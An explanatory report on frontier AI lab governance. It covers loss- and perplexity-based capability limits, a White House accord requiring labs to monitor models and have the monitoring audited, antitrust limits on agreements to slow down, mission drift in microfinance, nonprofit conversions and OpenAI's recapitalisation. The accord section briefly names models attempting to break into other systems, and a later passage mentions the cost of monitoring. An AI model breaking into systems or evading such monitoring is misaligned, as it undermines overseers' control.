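Hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published their own plan. They called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Companies would raise these limits only as they proved that their safeguards work. Parekh notes that the plan included no waiting period, no enforcement and no role for government.

To measure such limits, OpenAI's chief scientist had already proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that labs compare their models by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text. At each point a model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its *loss* is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that came next, and its perplexity is e^loss. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one quarter has a loss of about 1.39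 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year since February. With loss measured in natural logarithms, perplexity had been falling about 2 percent a year and is now falling about 14 percent. The faster rate is based on less than a year of models, but it fits Amodei's claim that progress has sped up.

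Anthropic answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each lab would individually adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

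Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It measures a model after pretraining but before the reinforcement learning in which the model learns to write code or solve scientific problems. A lab could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still build a much more capable system. Rivals also can't repeat OpenAI's test unless OpenAI shares the code it used.

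Even so, this exchange is unusually good evidence that one lab can encourage another to cooperate, because both companies explained what they were responding to. Pachocki linked to Amodei's September essay when he wrote that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed the benefit to competitors of seeing where OpenAI stood. Kaplan said he was "responding in kind". In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI for publishing despite the real disadvantage to itself. Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit, since Pachocki had separately called for voluntary slowdowns. A lab that learns from a rival's curve that it has fallen behind may also decide to speed up.

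### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September 2026, between Amodei's two essays, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

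Under the accord, each company should monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and for attempts to break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

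The accord is voluntary. Gan observes that it sets no penalties, doesn't require companies to publish the audits and doesn't limit speed. In his model, each lab therefore has as much to gain from racing as before. Better audits could still reduce the danger by making safety research more productive, but the labs would respond by racing faster, cancelling roughly 26 to 34 percent of the benefit.

Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. An auditor may see much less than someone with an employee's access, though, so the resemblance depends on what each company lets auditors see. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei told journalists the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks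 treated it as an accomplishment. The accord leaves room for later laws, but politicians who oppose regulation can cite it as evidence that laws are unnecessary.

### One more lab at the table

A new safety-focused lab may be keen to sign a voluntary agreement and may persuade others to sign, but it also adds another party whose consent is needed. If three labs each have an independent 80 percent chance of accepting a limit on speed, and the limit works only if all of them accept, the chance of agreement is 0.8³, or 51 percent. Adding even a lab that is 95 percent likely to accept lowers that chance to 49 percent.

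The newcomer has to raise each of the other labs' chances of signing from 80 to about 81.4 percent to offset the effect of its own arrival. A lab that shows how to verify a promise could easily do that. But if its presence makes the others more suspicious and lowers their chances to 75 percent, the chance of agreement falls to 40 percent. Real labs watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, but the calculation shows why a lab's effect on other signatories can matter more than its own willingness to sign.

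When people leave one lab to found another, there is some reason to expect suspicion between the two. Amodei, Brockman and Musk had all been at OpenAI before they signed the accord for three different companies, and Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's low opinion of its rivals has hampered cooperation. Just after the accord, Anthropic said that "you can't do safety from second place." If several labs believe this, no agreed pace can satisfy them all, because only one can be first.

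So far, distrust has not stopped rivals from cooperating in ways that required little sacrifice. They signed the accord together, and OpenAI and Anthropic have exchanged data that each had reason to keep secret. Neither case shows that the labs would accept a joint limit when one of them is about to take the lead.

A law has an advantage over an agreement because it can bind a lab that doesn't consent. An additional safety-focused lab can't block a law by withholding its consent, but it can lobby for a weaker one, as critics accuse Anthropic of having done.

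### When cooperation looks like a cartel

Labs that trust one another may still break the law if they agree to slow down. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, without weighing their benefits. They judge others under the *rule of reason*, under which they weigh the harm to competition against the gains.

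Suppose three labs each plan to spend $10 billion on a training run and agree to wait a year. They avoid $30 billion of spending that year and can keep selling their old models without fear that a rival will release a better one. Their customers wait longer for better models. The labs may be preventing a catastrophe, but a cartel could make the same agreement for profit. Gan's common rule has the same problem, since it maximises the labs' joint payoff and leaves out the benefit to customers.

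A safety motive may not be a sufficient defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that the rule of reason does not allow the defence that competition itself is harmful. Labs would have to make a similar argument about the AI race.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, examines the kinds of cooperation that carry legal risk, including joint testing, sharing incident reports, pooling computing power and agreeing to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. The legal worries include restricting output, dividing up the market and exchanging sensitive commercial information. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter companies. Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 to explain what the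 law permits. Felstead wants Congress or the regulators to create clear protections for safety work, modelled on existing ones for joint research.

Some forms of cooperation probably carry less antitrust risk. Gan notes that the Justice Department judges qualifying research ventures and standard-setting under the rule of reason, though he cites lawyers who think even the regular meetings under the accord may raise antitrust concerns. Outside evaluators could confirm that a lab is keeping a promise without showing its commercial secrets to rivals. Having each lab adopt limits individually, as OpenAI proposes, may also be legally safer than a signed agreement, but a court could still treat coordinated public promises as an agreement.

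Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A statute would be the simplest solution, because companies that obey the same law have not made a private deal. American courts also generally let competitors lobby for a law together. But President Trump would normally have to sign a federal statute, and he told reporters at the signing of the accord that AI firms should police themselves.

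## How organisations founded for a mission drift from it

If AI companies are to police themselves, it matters whether a lab that starts out careful stays that way. *Mission drift* is a lasting shift in an organisation's decisions away from its founding purpose, usually toward revenue or growth. Most research on it concerns *social enterprises*, which try to solve a social problem by selling something. Microfinance lenders are the best-studied example.

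### Changing the means or changing the mission

An organisation can change a lot without drifting from its mission. Suppose a charity founded to prevent malaria stops giving out bed nets and starts paying for vaccines. If vaccines save more lives for the same money, the charity has found a better way to pursue its mission. If it switched because its largest donor makes vaccines, it has probably drifted. The two decisions look the same from outside, so it helps to know what evidence changed the charity's mind, and whether it would still have switched if switching had meant losing donations.

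Grimes, Williams and Zhao, in *Anchors Aweigh* (2019), define mission drift as a gap that outsiders perceive between an organisation's actions and its image. They argue that this gap can make an organisation look less authentic but more responsive to a changing world. For instance, the video-rental chain Blockbuster was slow to change its business, while Netflix repeatedly disrupted its own. Grimes (2019) calls it a "lazy and often false assumption" that new directions damage a company.

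That defence suits ordinary companies better than breakaway labs. Netflix's investors mainly wanted a company that made money, whereas a lab founded to reduce a danger can make money and still fail at its purpose. Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020), in *Anchors Aweigh?*, replied that scholars need a theory of "mission" before a theory of "drift". In practice, too, people who disagree about what an organisation was for will disagree about whether it has drifted.

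### How the shift happens

An organisation can drift from its mission without anyone deciding to give it up. Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair (2014), in *The governance of social enterprises*, describe two accountability problems that make this more likely. A social enterprise must answer for both its social and its financial results, and it must answer to several groups that may want different things.

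*Governance in integrated hybrid organizations* (Wolf and Mair, 2019) distinguishes between *differentiated* enterprises, which pursue profit and their mission through separate activities, and *integrated* ones, which pursue both through a single activity. A museum with a café is differentiated, and drift there is fairly easy to see because the café's profits stop reaching the galleries. Drift is harder to see in an integrated enterprise such as a microlender, because one loan may help a borrower and another may ruin her, yet both can look equally good in the accounts.

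By the founders' argument, a frontier lab is also integrated, because the same model earns revenue, gives safety researchers something to study and gives the lab influence over its rivals. Almost anything that helps the business can therefore look like progress on the mission.

Mission drift often begins with money. Grimes and colleagues argue that when an organisation depends on outsiders for resources, its members turn their attention to whoever controls most of those resources. They expect wealth to have a similar effect, because leaders with plenty to spare are freer to pursue other things. Their example is America Online, whose soaring share price let it buy Time Warner for $165 billion. They expect organisations that can cover their costs but have little left over to stay closest to their core business. Grimes and colleagues base this U-shaped relationship on earlier research, but it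 is a proposal they don't test. If they are right, a frontier lab is at risk of drift for both reasons, since it relies on a few suppliers for computing power and can raise tens of billions of dollars from investors.

The pressure to drift is greater because a lab can count its revenue every quarter but not the catastrophes it has prevented. TriplePundit, summarising the work of Ebrahim and colleagues, reports that monitoring social results can help directors protect a mission while making a profit, but that is hard to do when the result is a disaster that didn't happen. New ways of measuring and managing can also bring in new values. Grimes and colleagues cite a study of liberal arts colleges that adopted enrolment management systems as an administrative tool. The systems brought in market values that clashed with the colleges' older commitment to teaching.

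Growth changes who makes the decisions. Anthropic grew from about 50 people to around 500 in two years, so at least nine-tenths of its staff were new. They may have cared about safety as much as the founders did, but many of them joined a company that was already selling a product. An organisation can also drift without making any large decision. In another study that Grimes and colleagues cite, a church departed radically from its past through small, uncoordinated changes that built on one another.

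Members may eventually reinterpret the mission so that growth counts as serving it. Zarkesh, who came to see Anthropic this way after he left, writes that biases are particularly hard to recognise when intelligent, well-intentioned colleagues share them. Outsiders may also miss much of the change. Grimes and colleagues expect people to judge a change more kindly if leaders coordinate it and present it as building on what came before. They cite Google, which observers considered enterprising when it moved from organising the world's information into robotics and biotechnology. A well-planned departure from a mission may therefore attract less criticism than a muddled one, even if it goes further.

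### Compartamos

The Mexican lender Compartamos is among the best-known cases of suspected drift. It began in 1990 as a nonprofit that made small loans to poor women, mainly in the countryside. In 2000, when it had 60,000 borrowers, it moved its lending to a for-profit company to raise commercial money and grow faster. By the end of 2006 it had 616,000 borrowers.

In April 2007 the owners, who had originally invested about $6 million, sold about 30 percent of the company to new investors for roughly $450 million. CGAP (2007), a development group that had given the nonprofit a $2 million grant, calculated that the owners' investment had earned about 100 percent a year for eight years.

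Much of this came from interest. CGAP put the yield on Compartamos's loans at about 86 percent in 2005, and a tax on the interest raised the cost to borrowers to nearly 100 percent. The timing of payments made the loans even more expensive, because a borrower who pays interest every week can't use that money in her business. The Center for Global Development worked through a loan with a simple rate of 79.1 percent a year, or about 1.52 percent a week. Compounded over 52 weeks, that comes to about 119 percent, close to the 116.9 percent that Compartamos reported.

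Private shareholders received about $150 million from the sale. Most of the rest went to organisations with a public purpose, including more than $100 million to the original nonprofit, which planned to spend it on health and nutrition for poor Mexicans. CGAP, which had an interest in the matter as a donor, concluded that its grants and those of other donors had not enriched private investors, because the nonprofits had kept the money or used it to buy shares for themselves. CGAP found the size of the profits harder to justify. Salmon (2007), in *Outsize Returns From Investing in Microfinance*, read CGAP's full report as a concession that the profits came at the expense of the poor people Compartamos was founded to serve.

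Whether Compartamos drifted from its mission depends on what that mission was. It succeeded if the aim was to bring credit to as many poor women as possible, since it kept more than 80 percent of its profits to finance growth and reached ten times as many borrowers. But if the aim was to make those women better off, it is hard to see why they had to pay enough to earn the owners 53 percent a year on their capital. Ashta and Hudon use the case in *To whom should we be fair?* to argue that fairness to one group often comes at another's expense.

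A profit motive does not fully explain the rates. CGAP observed that nonprofit lenders to poor Mexicans also charged very high interest. The high rates at Compartamos also arose while organisations with a development mission held most of the shares. Until the 2007 sale, the original nonprofit, ACCION (an American nonprofit) and the World Bank's investment arm together owned about 68 percent of the company. According to CGAP, the buyers were mostly mainstream fund managers and other commercial investors, who had less reason to want lower rates.

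### Whether lenders leave the poor behind

Muhammad Yunus, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work in microfinance, accused several lenders of mission drift in 2011. Two large studies had already tested for such drift, using average loan size as a rough guide to how poor a lender's clients were.

Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch's *Financial Performance and Outreach* (2007) compares 124 lenders in 49 countries. The table gives averages for three types of lender.

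| Type of lender | Average loan | Clients who were women | Return on assets | Subsidies as a share of funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village banks | $149 | 88% | −8% | More than a third |
| Solidarity groups | $431 | 75% | −5% | 28% |
| Individual lenders | $1,220 | 46% | +1% | 11% |

A lender that wanted to stop relying on subsidies would be tempted to move down this table. The Grameen Bank in Bangladesh and BancoSol in Bolivia, which pioneered group lending, had switched to lending to individuals. But among individual lenders, the more financially self-sufficient ones made smaller loans and lent to more women, which Cull and colleagues call "reverse mission drift". Larger and older individual lenders made bigger loans. The study has only one observation for each lender, so it can't show whether the older ones had moved away from the poor or had always made bigger loans.

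Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance mission drift?*, followed 379 lenders in 74 countries over time, using rating agencies' reports covering 1998 to 2008. They found no drift in the industry as a whole. The average loan did not grow, although income per person in developing countries nearly doubled. Lending to groups and in rural areas increased, and only the lenders' preference for women weakened.

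The study also explains when a lender is likely to drift. Lenders that made more profit per client gave larger loans, as Yunus feared, but high costs had a stronger effect. A rise of one standard deviation in profit per client increased loan size by about 0.54 standard deviations, and the same rise in cost increased it by about 0.85. Small loans are expensive to make for their size, so an inefficient lender needs bigger ones to cover its costs. Mersland and Strøm think that lenders' growing efficiency offset the effect of profit on loan size. They also criticise McIntosh and Wydick's model, in which competition excludes the poorest borrowers, because it assumes a fixed number of clients, whereas the number of borrowers in their own data grew 44 percent a year.

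The lenders in this sample had chosen to be rated, usually to attract funding, and most supplied only about four years of data. Such a study could miss a slow drift. A later study, *Adoption of commercial approach by MFIs*, did find drift across a large group of countries, where commercial lenders reached more borrowers but made larger loans.

Loan size is a disputed measure of mission drift because it can rise for good reasons. Cull and colleagues point out that successful clients need bigger loans as their businesses grow, and a lender that provides them hasn't abandoned anybody. An average also doesn't show who gets the loans. If a lender with 1,000 poor clients who borrow $100 each adds 500 better-off clients who borrow $700 each, its average loan triples to $300. Yet it still serves every poor client it had, and the larger loans may help to pay for the small ones. Loan size also ignores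 the price of credit, so a lender could charge 100 percent interest on tiny loans and show no drift by this measure.

Any simple measure of drift at an AI lab would have similar faults. If a lab grew from 50 staff, 25 of them safety researchers, to 5,000 staff with 500 on safety, its safety staff would have grown twentyfold but shrunk from half of the total to a tenth. Whether that counts as drift depends on how much danger the work of the other 4,500 people adds.

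Mersland and Strøm's finding about costs may be more useful for AI. It suggests that reducing the cost of a mission can protect it better than resisting profit does. OpenAI's newest monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors, and lowering that figure would make the monitoring easier to keep when competition intensifies.

### Anthropic's position on the frontier

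Zarkesh does not date Anthropic's move from doubt about capabilities research to pushing the frontier, but the company's public record shows the same trend until the autumn of 2026.

| Date | What Anthropic said or did |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | Said it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and had begun releasing Claude now that it was less far ahead of public models |
| April 2023 | Planned a model ten times as capable as the best then available, according to a pitch to investors that TechCrunch obtained |
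| March 2024 | Released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable public model |
| October 2024 | Released an AI agent that could operate a computer, before its rivals did |
| February 2026 | Dropped its pledge to pause, arguing that it could not do safety research if it fell behind |
| Autumn 2026 | Said that "you can't do safety from second place" |
| November 2026 | Put off its next pretraining run until at least January and moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security |

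Zarkesh's recollection is the main evidence for the claim that Anthropic came to see progress toward self-improving AI as desirable. In public, the company has mostly warned about such AI.

The record supports a charge of drift because nearly every change before September 2026 also helped Anthropic to grow. An organisation that was only following the evidence would probably have found some reason to do less. Anthropic's legal purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Every position in the table is compatible with that purpose, so it doesn't help to settle whether the company has drifted.

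Anthropic's defenders can answer that caution about advancing the frontier was always a means of lowering the risk from AI. In 2022, holding Claude back might have prevented a race. Once ChatGPT started one, the same restraint would have achieved much less, and a company that wanted to influence its rivals had to stay close to them in capability. Anthropic later used its lead to delay Mythos, which a trailing lab could not have done. Its decisions of November 2026 also went against its commercial interest, and are the best evidence that its mission still limits what it does.

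Adaptation explains the decisions of 2023 quite well, because ChatGPT had changed the situation. It explains less convincingly why Anthropic later moved from staying near the frontier to insisting on first place. No single event explains that move the way ChatGPT explains the 2023 decisions, and Amodei accepts that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. The case for adaptation would be stronger if Anthropic had said in advance what would make it give up the lead.

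Anthropic's plans may also have changed less than its public statements did, since its stated wish not to speed up AI and the pitch to investors came only a month apart. Karen Hao reports that the founders hurried to leave OpenAI in 2020 because the cost of training frontier models was rising and they had little time left to build a competitor. If they always meant to compete at the frontier, Anthropic did not drift from its private plans, but some of its early supporters may have misunderstood what they were supporting.

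### Pressure from staff and suppliers

Founders who worry about drift usually try to protect the company from its shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter, argues that shareholders were the wrong group for OpenAI and Anthropic to guard against.

The term *amoral drift* comes from Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who explained how a public company can abandon its principles even if most of its shareholders share them. Suppose a bidder offers to buy the company and run it in a more profitable but harmful way. One shareholder would gain $1,000 from the bid, but would give up $50,000 to prevent the harm if the choice were hers alone. If her shares have a one in 100,000 chance of deciding the outcome, the harm counts for only 50 cents in her decision, so she sells, and other shareholders do the same. The directors expect this and adopt the harmful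 strategy themselves to keep the bidder away. Many directors also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law obliges them to maximise profit.

When the chapter appeared, neither AI company had public shareholders of this kind. Instead they had what the chapter calls *superstakeholders*, staff and suppliers who own a stake in future profits and also provide something the company can't do without. Start-ups have to create them because they have too little cash to pay for rare skills and huge amounts of computing power. Employees whose shares might make them rich have more reason to favour a profitable gamble than those on a plain salary, who tend to want a stable employer.

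The main evidence comes from November 2023, when the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman. The board had no shareholders to satisfy and no duty to make a profit. But employees threatened to leave in large numbers, and Microsoft, a major investor that also supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered them all jobs. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The employees had a lot of money at stake, since a share sale three months later valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

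By the chapter's own account, this explanation is partly speculation. Many employees may simply have trusted Altman more than the board. Powerful staff can also defend a mission, as Andrew Freedman suggested when he said that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused training in August 2026. The argument fits suppliers better, because a cloud company has no comparable attachment to safety. Amazon and Google have each invested heavily in Anthropic. Anthropic also sold shares to the public in November 2026, so it may face the pressure that Hart and Zingales described, depending on how much power those shareholders have.

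As one remedy, the chapter considers giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. These awards usually pay out after about three years, but some dangers may take far longer to appear. Whoever measures safety would also have great influence over employees' pay. A company could also borrow cheaply from investors who share its aims and use the cash to pay staff and suppliers, so it could give them fewer shares. In one version, the debt would turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, reducing the value of everyone else's stake.

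Such loans need lenders who will accept a lower return for the sake of the mission, and the chapter argues that there are probably too few of them to pay for frontier AI. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its restructuring, saying that donations and capped-profit investments could not cover the enormous cost.

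## What happens when nonprofits become for-profit companies

If donations can't cover a nonprofit's plans, its directors may turn to investors. A *nonprofit conversion* transfers a nonprofit's assets or control to a for-profit company. Hundreds of American hospitals and several large health insurers have converted, so researchers have been able to measure what changed. OpenAI completed a far larger conversion in October 2025, after a review under the same kind of charity law.

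### How a charity becomes a business

Nobody owns a nonprofit, and its property and profits have to keep serving its charitable purpose. The directors of a nonprofit hospital therefore can't just issue themselves shares in it. A company that takes over the hospital has to pay the charity a fair price.

Suppose a nonprofit hospital has buildings and savings worth $80 million and debts of $30 million, but a buyer who expects steady profits would pay $120 million for it and take on the debts. If the new for-profit company takes on the debts but pays the charity only $50 million, the value of the assets minus the debts, the charity loses $70 million to the new shareholders. The hospital's managers may be among those shareholders, which gives them a motive to accept a low price, so an independent valuation is important.

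The state attorney general then reviews the deal and can oppose it or accept it with conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice explains in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". These beneficiaries have no practical way to negotiate for themselves.

When a nonprofit becomes a for-profit company, the proceeds, in cash or shares, normally go to a foundation that carries on the charitable work. If a nonprofit hospital is sold for cash, for example, the foundation might pay for local clinics while the new owners run the hospital.

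### Hospitals after conversion

Economists disagree about what to expect when a nonprofit hospital becomes for-profit. *Corporate behavior when running the firm for stakeholders* (2025) explains that the hospital might drop unprofitable services its community values, or it might become efficient enough to improve both its finances and its community work.

In 2014, Joynt, Orav and Jha used Medicare patients' records to compare 237 hospitals that became for-profit with 631 similar hospitals that did not (HealthDay, *Hospital Conversion to For-Profit Status Ups Financial Margins*, 2014). Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converting hospitals and 0.4 points at the others. Death rates and the quality of routine care did not change detectably. The proportion of poor or minority patients did not fall either, according to the Harvard Gazette (2014), in which Jha called the focus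 on ownership "a distraction" for anyone who wants better hospital care.

Earlier hospital conversions may have done more harm. The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* notes that most older data came from the 1990s, when conversions were generally associated with higher margins but also higher death rates.

Horwitz and Nichols's work on competition suggests one reason why later conversions changed so little. Nonprofit hospitals with for-profit neighbours had already moved towards profitable services, so some had less to change when they converted. If that is the explanation, Joynt's result is better evidence that nonprofit status was a weak constraint than that it is safe to give up.

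The results are worse for hospitals that began under government control. *The Impact of Privatization* (Duggan, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) examines 258 that passed to private operators. It estimates that by the end of the study, privatisation led to about 920 additional deaths a year and saved local governments $694 million a year, or roughly $750,000 per additional death. Deaths rose among patients over 65, and among those aged 55 to 64, particularly in poorer areas. Privatisation did not affect nursing staffs, according to SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute.

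The privatised hospitals also took fewer Medicaid patients, because Medicaid pays hospitals less. Neighbouring hospitals seem to have treated the non-Medicaid patients who went elsewhere, but the total number of Medicaid patients treated in the area fell. Duggan and colleagues detected this fall only where a few hospitals dominated the market.

Goodair and colleagues reviewed 13 studies that followed hospitals in high-income countries before and after privatisation. They concluded that the quality of care typically fell (Medical Xpress, 2024).

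This evidence conflicts with Joynt's less directly than it may seem, because privatisation doesn't always mean a switch to for-profit status. A private operator can be another nonprofit. Government hospitals also probably treated more patients whom other hospitals didn't want, and those patients had more to lose from privatisation. The best recent evidence on for-profit conversions shows better finances and no measurable harm to patients.

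### Blue Cross insurers

Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers were originally nonprofits, but affiliates in 11 states later became for-profit companies. Dafny (2019), in *Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For Profit?*, studied the effects in 28 local markets. A conversion suddenly increases for-profit insurers' share of every market where the converting insurer operates, regardless of local conditions, so Dafny could estimate the effect of ownership with less risk of confusing it with the effects of those conditions.

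An earlier version of Dafny's study found that, on average, premiums, the proportion of people without insurance and the share of premiums spent on care did not change significantly after insurers converted. But premiums rose where the converting insurer had a large share of the market. Its rivals in those markets raised their premiums too, presumably because their customers now had less reason to switch. More families there also enrolled in Medicaid, which suggests that some had given up private insurance.

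Dafny concludes that for-profit insurers are more likely than nonprofits to use their market power. A small nonprofit insurer can't charge much more than its competitors, so its conversion changes little. A dominant one may have been holding its prices down and could stop doing so once it converts.

| Study | Change of ownership | What got worse | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joynt, Orav and Jha | 237 hospitals became for-profit | None of the main outcomes | Margins (which improved), routine care, deaths, proportion of poor or minority patients |
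| Duggan and colleagues | 258 government hospitals passed to private operators | Deaths among older patients, Medicaid patients' access to care | Nursing staffs, local governments' budgets (which improved) |
| Dafny | Blue Cross insurers in 11 states became for-profit | Premiums where the insurer was large | Average premiums, proportion uninsured, share of premiums spent on care |

### OpenAI's first structure, and the week it failed

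OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a *capped-profit* subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, in 2019 to raise money. The subsidiary's first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit. A limit that high would matter only if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable. Its founders took that possibility seriously because they thought a company that built AGI might capture a large part of the world's wealth.

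The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit could dismiss the chief executive without investors' approval. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors (Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) removed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave the public few details.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. The company agreed to Altman's return within five days of firing him. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed.

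The evidence is mixed on whether Altman's dismissal was a fight between safety and profit. A law firm hired by OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. Two months later, Toner said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both could be right if the directors had lost trust in Altman generally, including on safety.

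Whatever their reasons, the directors had complete legal power but still could not make their decision last. Directors of a charity hospital would face the same problem if all the doctors could move across the street together and take their patients with them.

### The abandoned plan

In 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on 9 October and coordinated it with Rob Bonta, her counterpart in California. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse the proposal. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets.

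OpenAI had a strong reason to settle, since SoftBank had made part of a planned $40 billion investment conditional on the restructuring. In May 2025, after pressure from both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. It still defended its plans in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to Bonta in which it accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions".

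Attorneys general Bonta and Jennings stopped OpenAI from removing nonprofit control, though they could not have known whether that control would make the company safer. They succeeded where OpenAI's directors had failed in 2023 because employees could not pressure state officials by threatening to leave the company, and investors needed the officials' consent.

### What the charity received

OpenAI completed a reorganisation of its ownership, called a recapitalisation, on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a *public benefit corporation* (a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance profit against a stated public benefit). Investors received ordinary shares, with no cap on their returns.

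According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation also received a *warrant*, which entitles it to additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI agreed, in return for Microsoft's consent, to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, though Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as supplier.

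Whether $130 billion was a fair price depends on what the nonprofit gave up. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz argues that the nonprofit had held most of the rights to future profits in a company worth well over $500 billion. He sees the settlement as a theft that negotiation made smaller but did not prevent.

An example with invented numbers shows why the question is hard. Suppose OpenAI has a 90 percent chance of being worth $200 billion and a 10 percent chance of being worth $4 trillion, and the caps entitle investors and staff to the first $500 billion. Under the old arrangement, the nonprofit would receive nothing in the likely case and $3.5 trillion in the unlikely one, an average of $350 billion. A 26 percent stake would bring it $52 billion and $1.04 trillion in the same two cases, an average of about $151 billion. The warrant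 would add nothing, because even $4 trillion is only eight times the company's value at the recapitalisation.

With these numbers, the old rights are worth more on average if the chance of the huge outcome is above about 2 percent. A charity might still prefer the shares because they are valuable even if OpenAI never builds anything close to AGI. But OpenAI's founders created it because they thought the huge outcome was a serious possibility, and the exchange cost the charity most in that outcome.

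OpenAI notes that the directors received independent financial advice and approved the terms unanimously. Relying on information from OpenAI, Bonta concluded that the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit and agreed not to object on that basis.

### The Foundation's powers and their limits

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains most of the terms. The Foundation holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or give other shareholders new rights to vote on directors.

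On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, attends meetings of the company's board but has no vote there. He told Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed his committee's role, so the conditions mostly preserved an existing check.

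California also required public reports on the mission at least once a year and regular meetings with the attorney general's office. OpenAI has to give the office 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or mission, and has to pay for any experts the office hires to examine the change. If OpenAI insisted on the change, the attorney general would still have to go to court to stop it. The Foundation's directors can also give up their special shares.

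A larger weakness is that the Foundation's board consists mostly of the people it is supposed to oversee. When OpenAI announced the structure, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI said this was to avoid "fragmented governance". California's remedy was annual training in the directors' separate duties, provided by the company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers.

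In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the OpenAI nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman might count as an attempt to do so, but its failure supports Weissman's point more than it weakens it.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI money in its early years, sued in 2024, accusing the company, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves. On 18 May 2026, a jury in Oakland, California, took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late (Michigan Public, 2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims.

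The verdict therefore didn't settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that the jurors also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped with a breach, or whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business should count against him. According to The Decoder (2026), OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk's gifts came without conditions and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. The lawyers were thus defending the restructuring by citing the race that OpenAI's founders had hoped to make safer.

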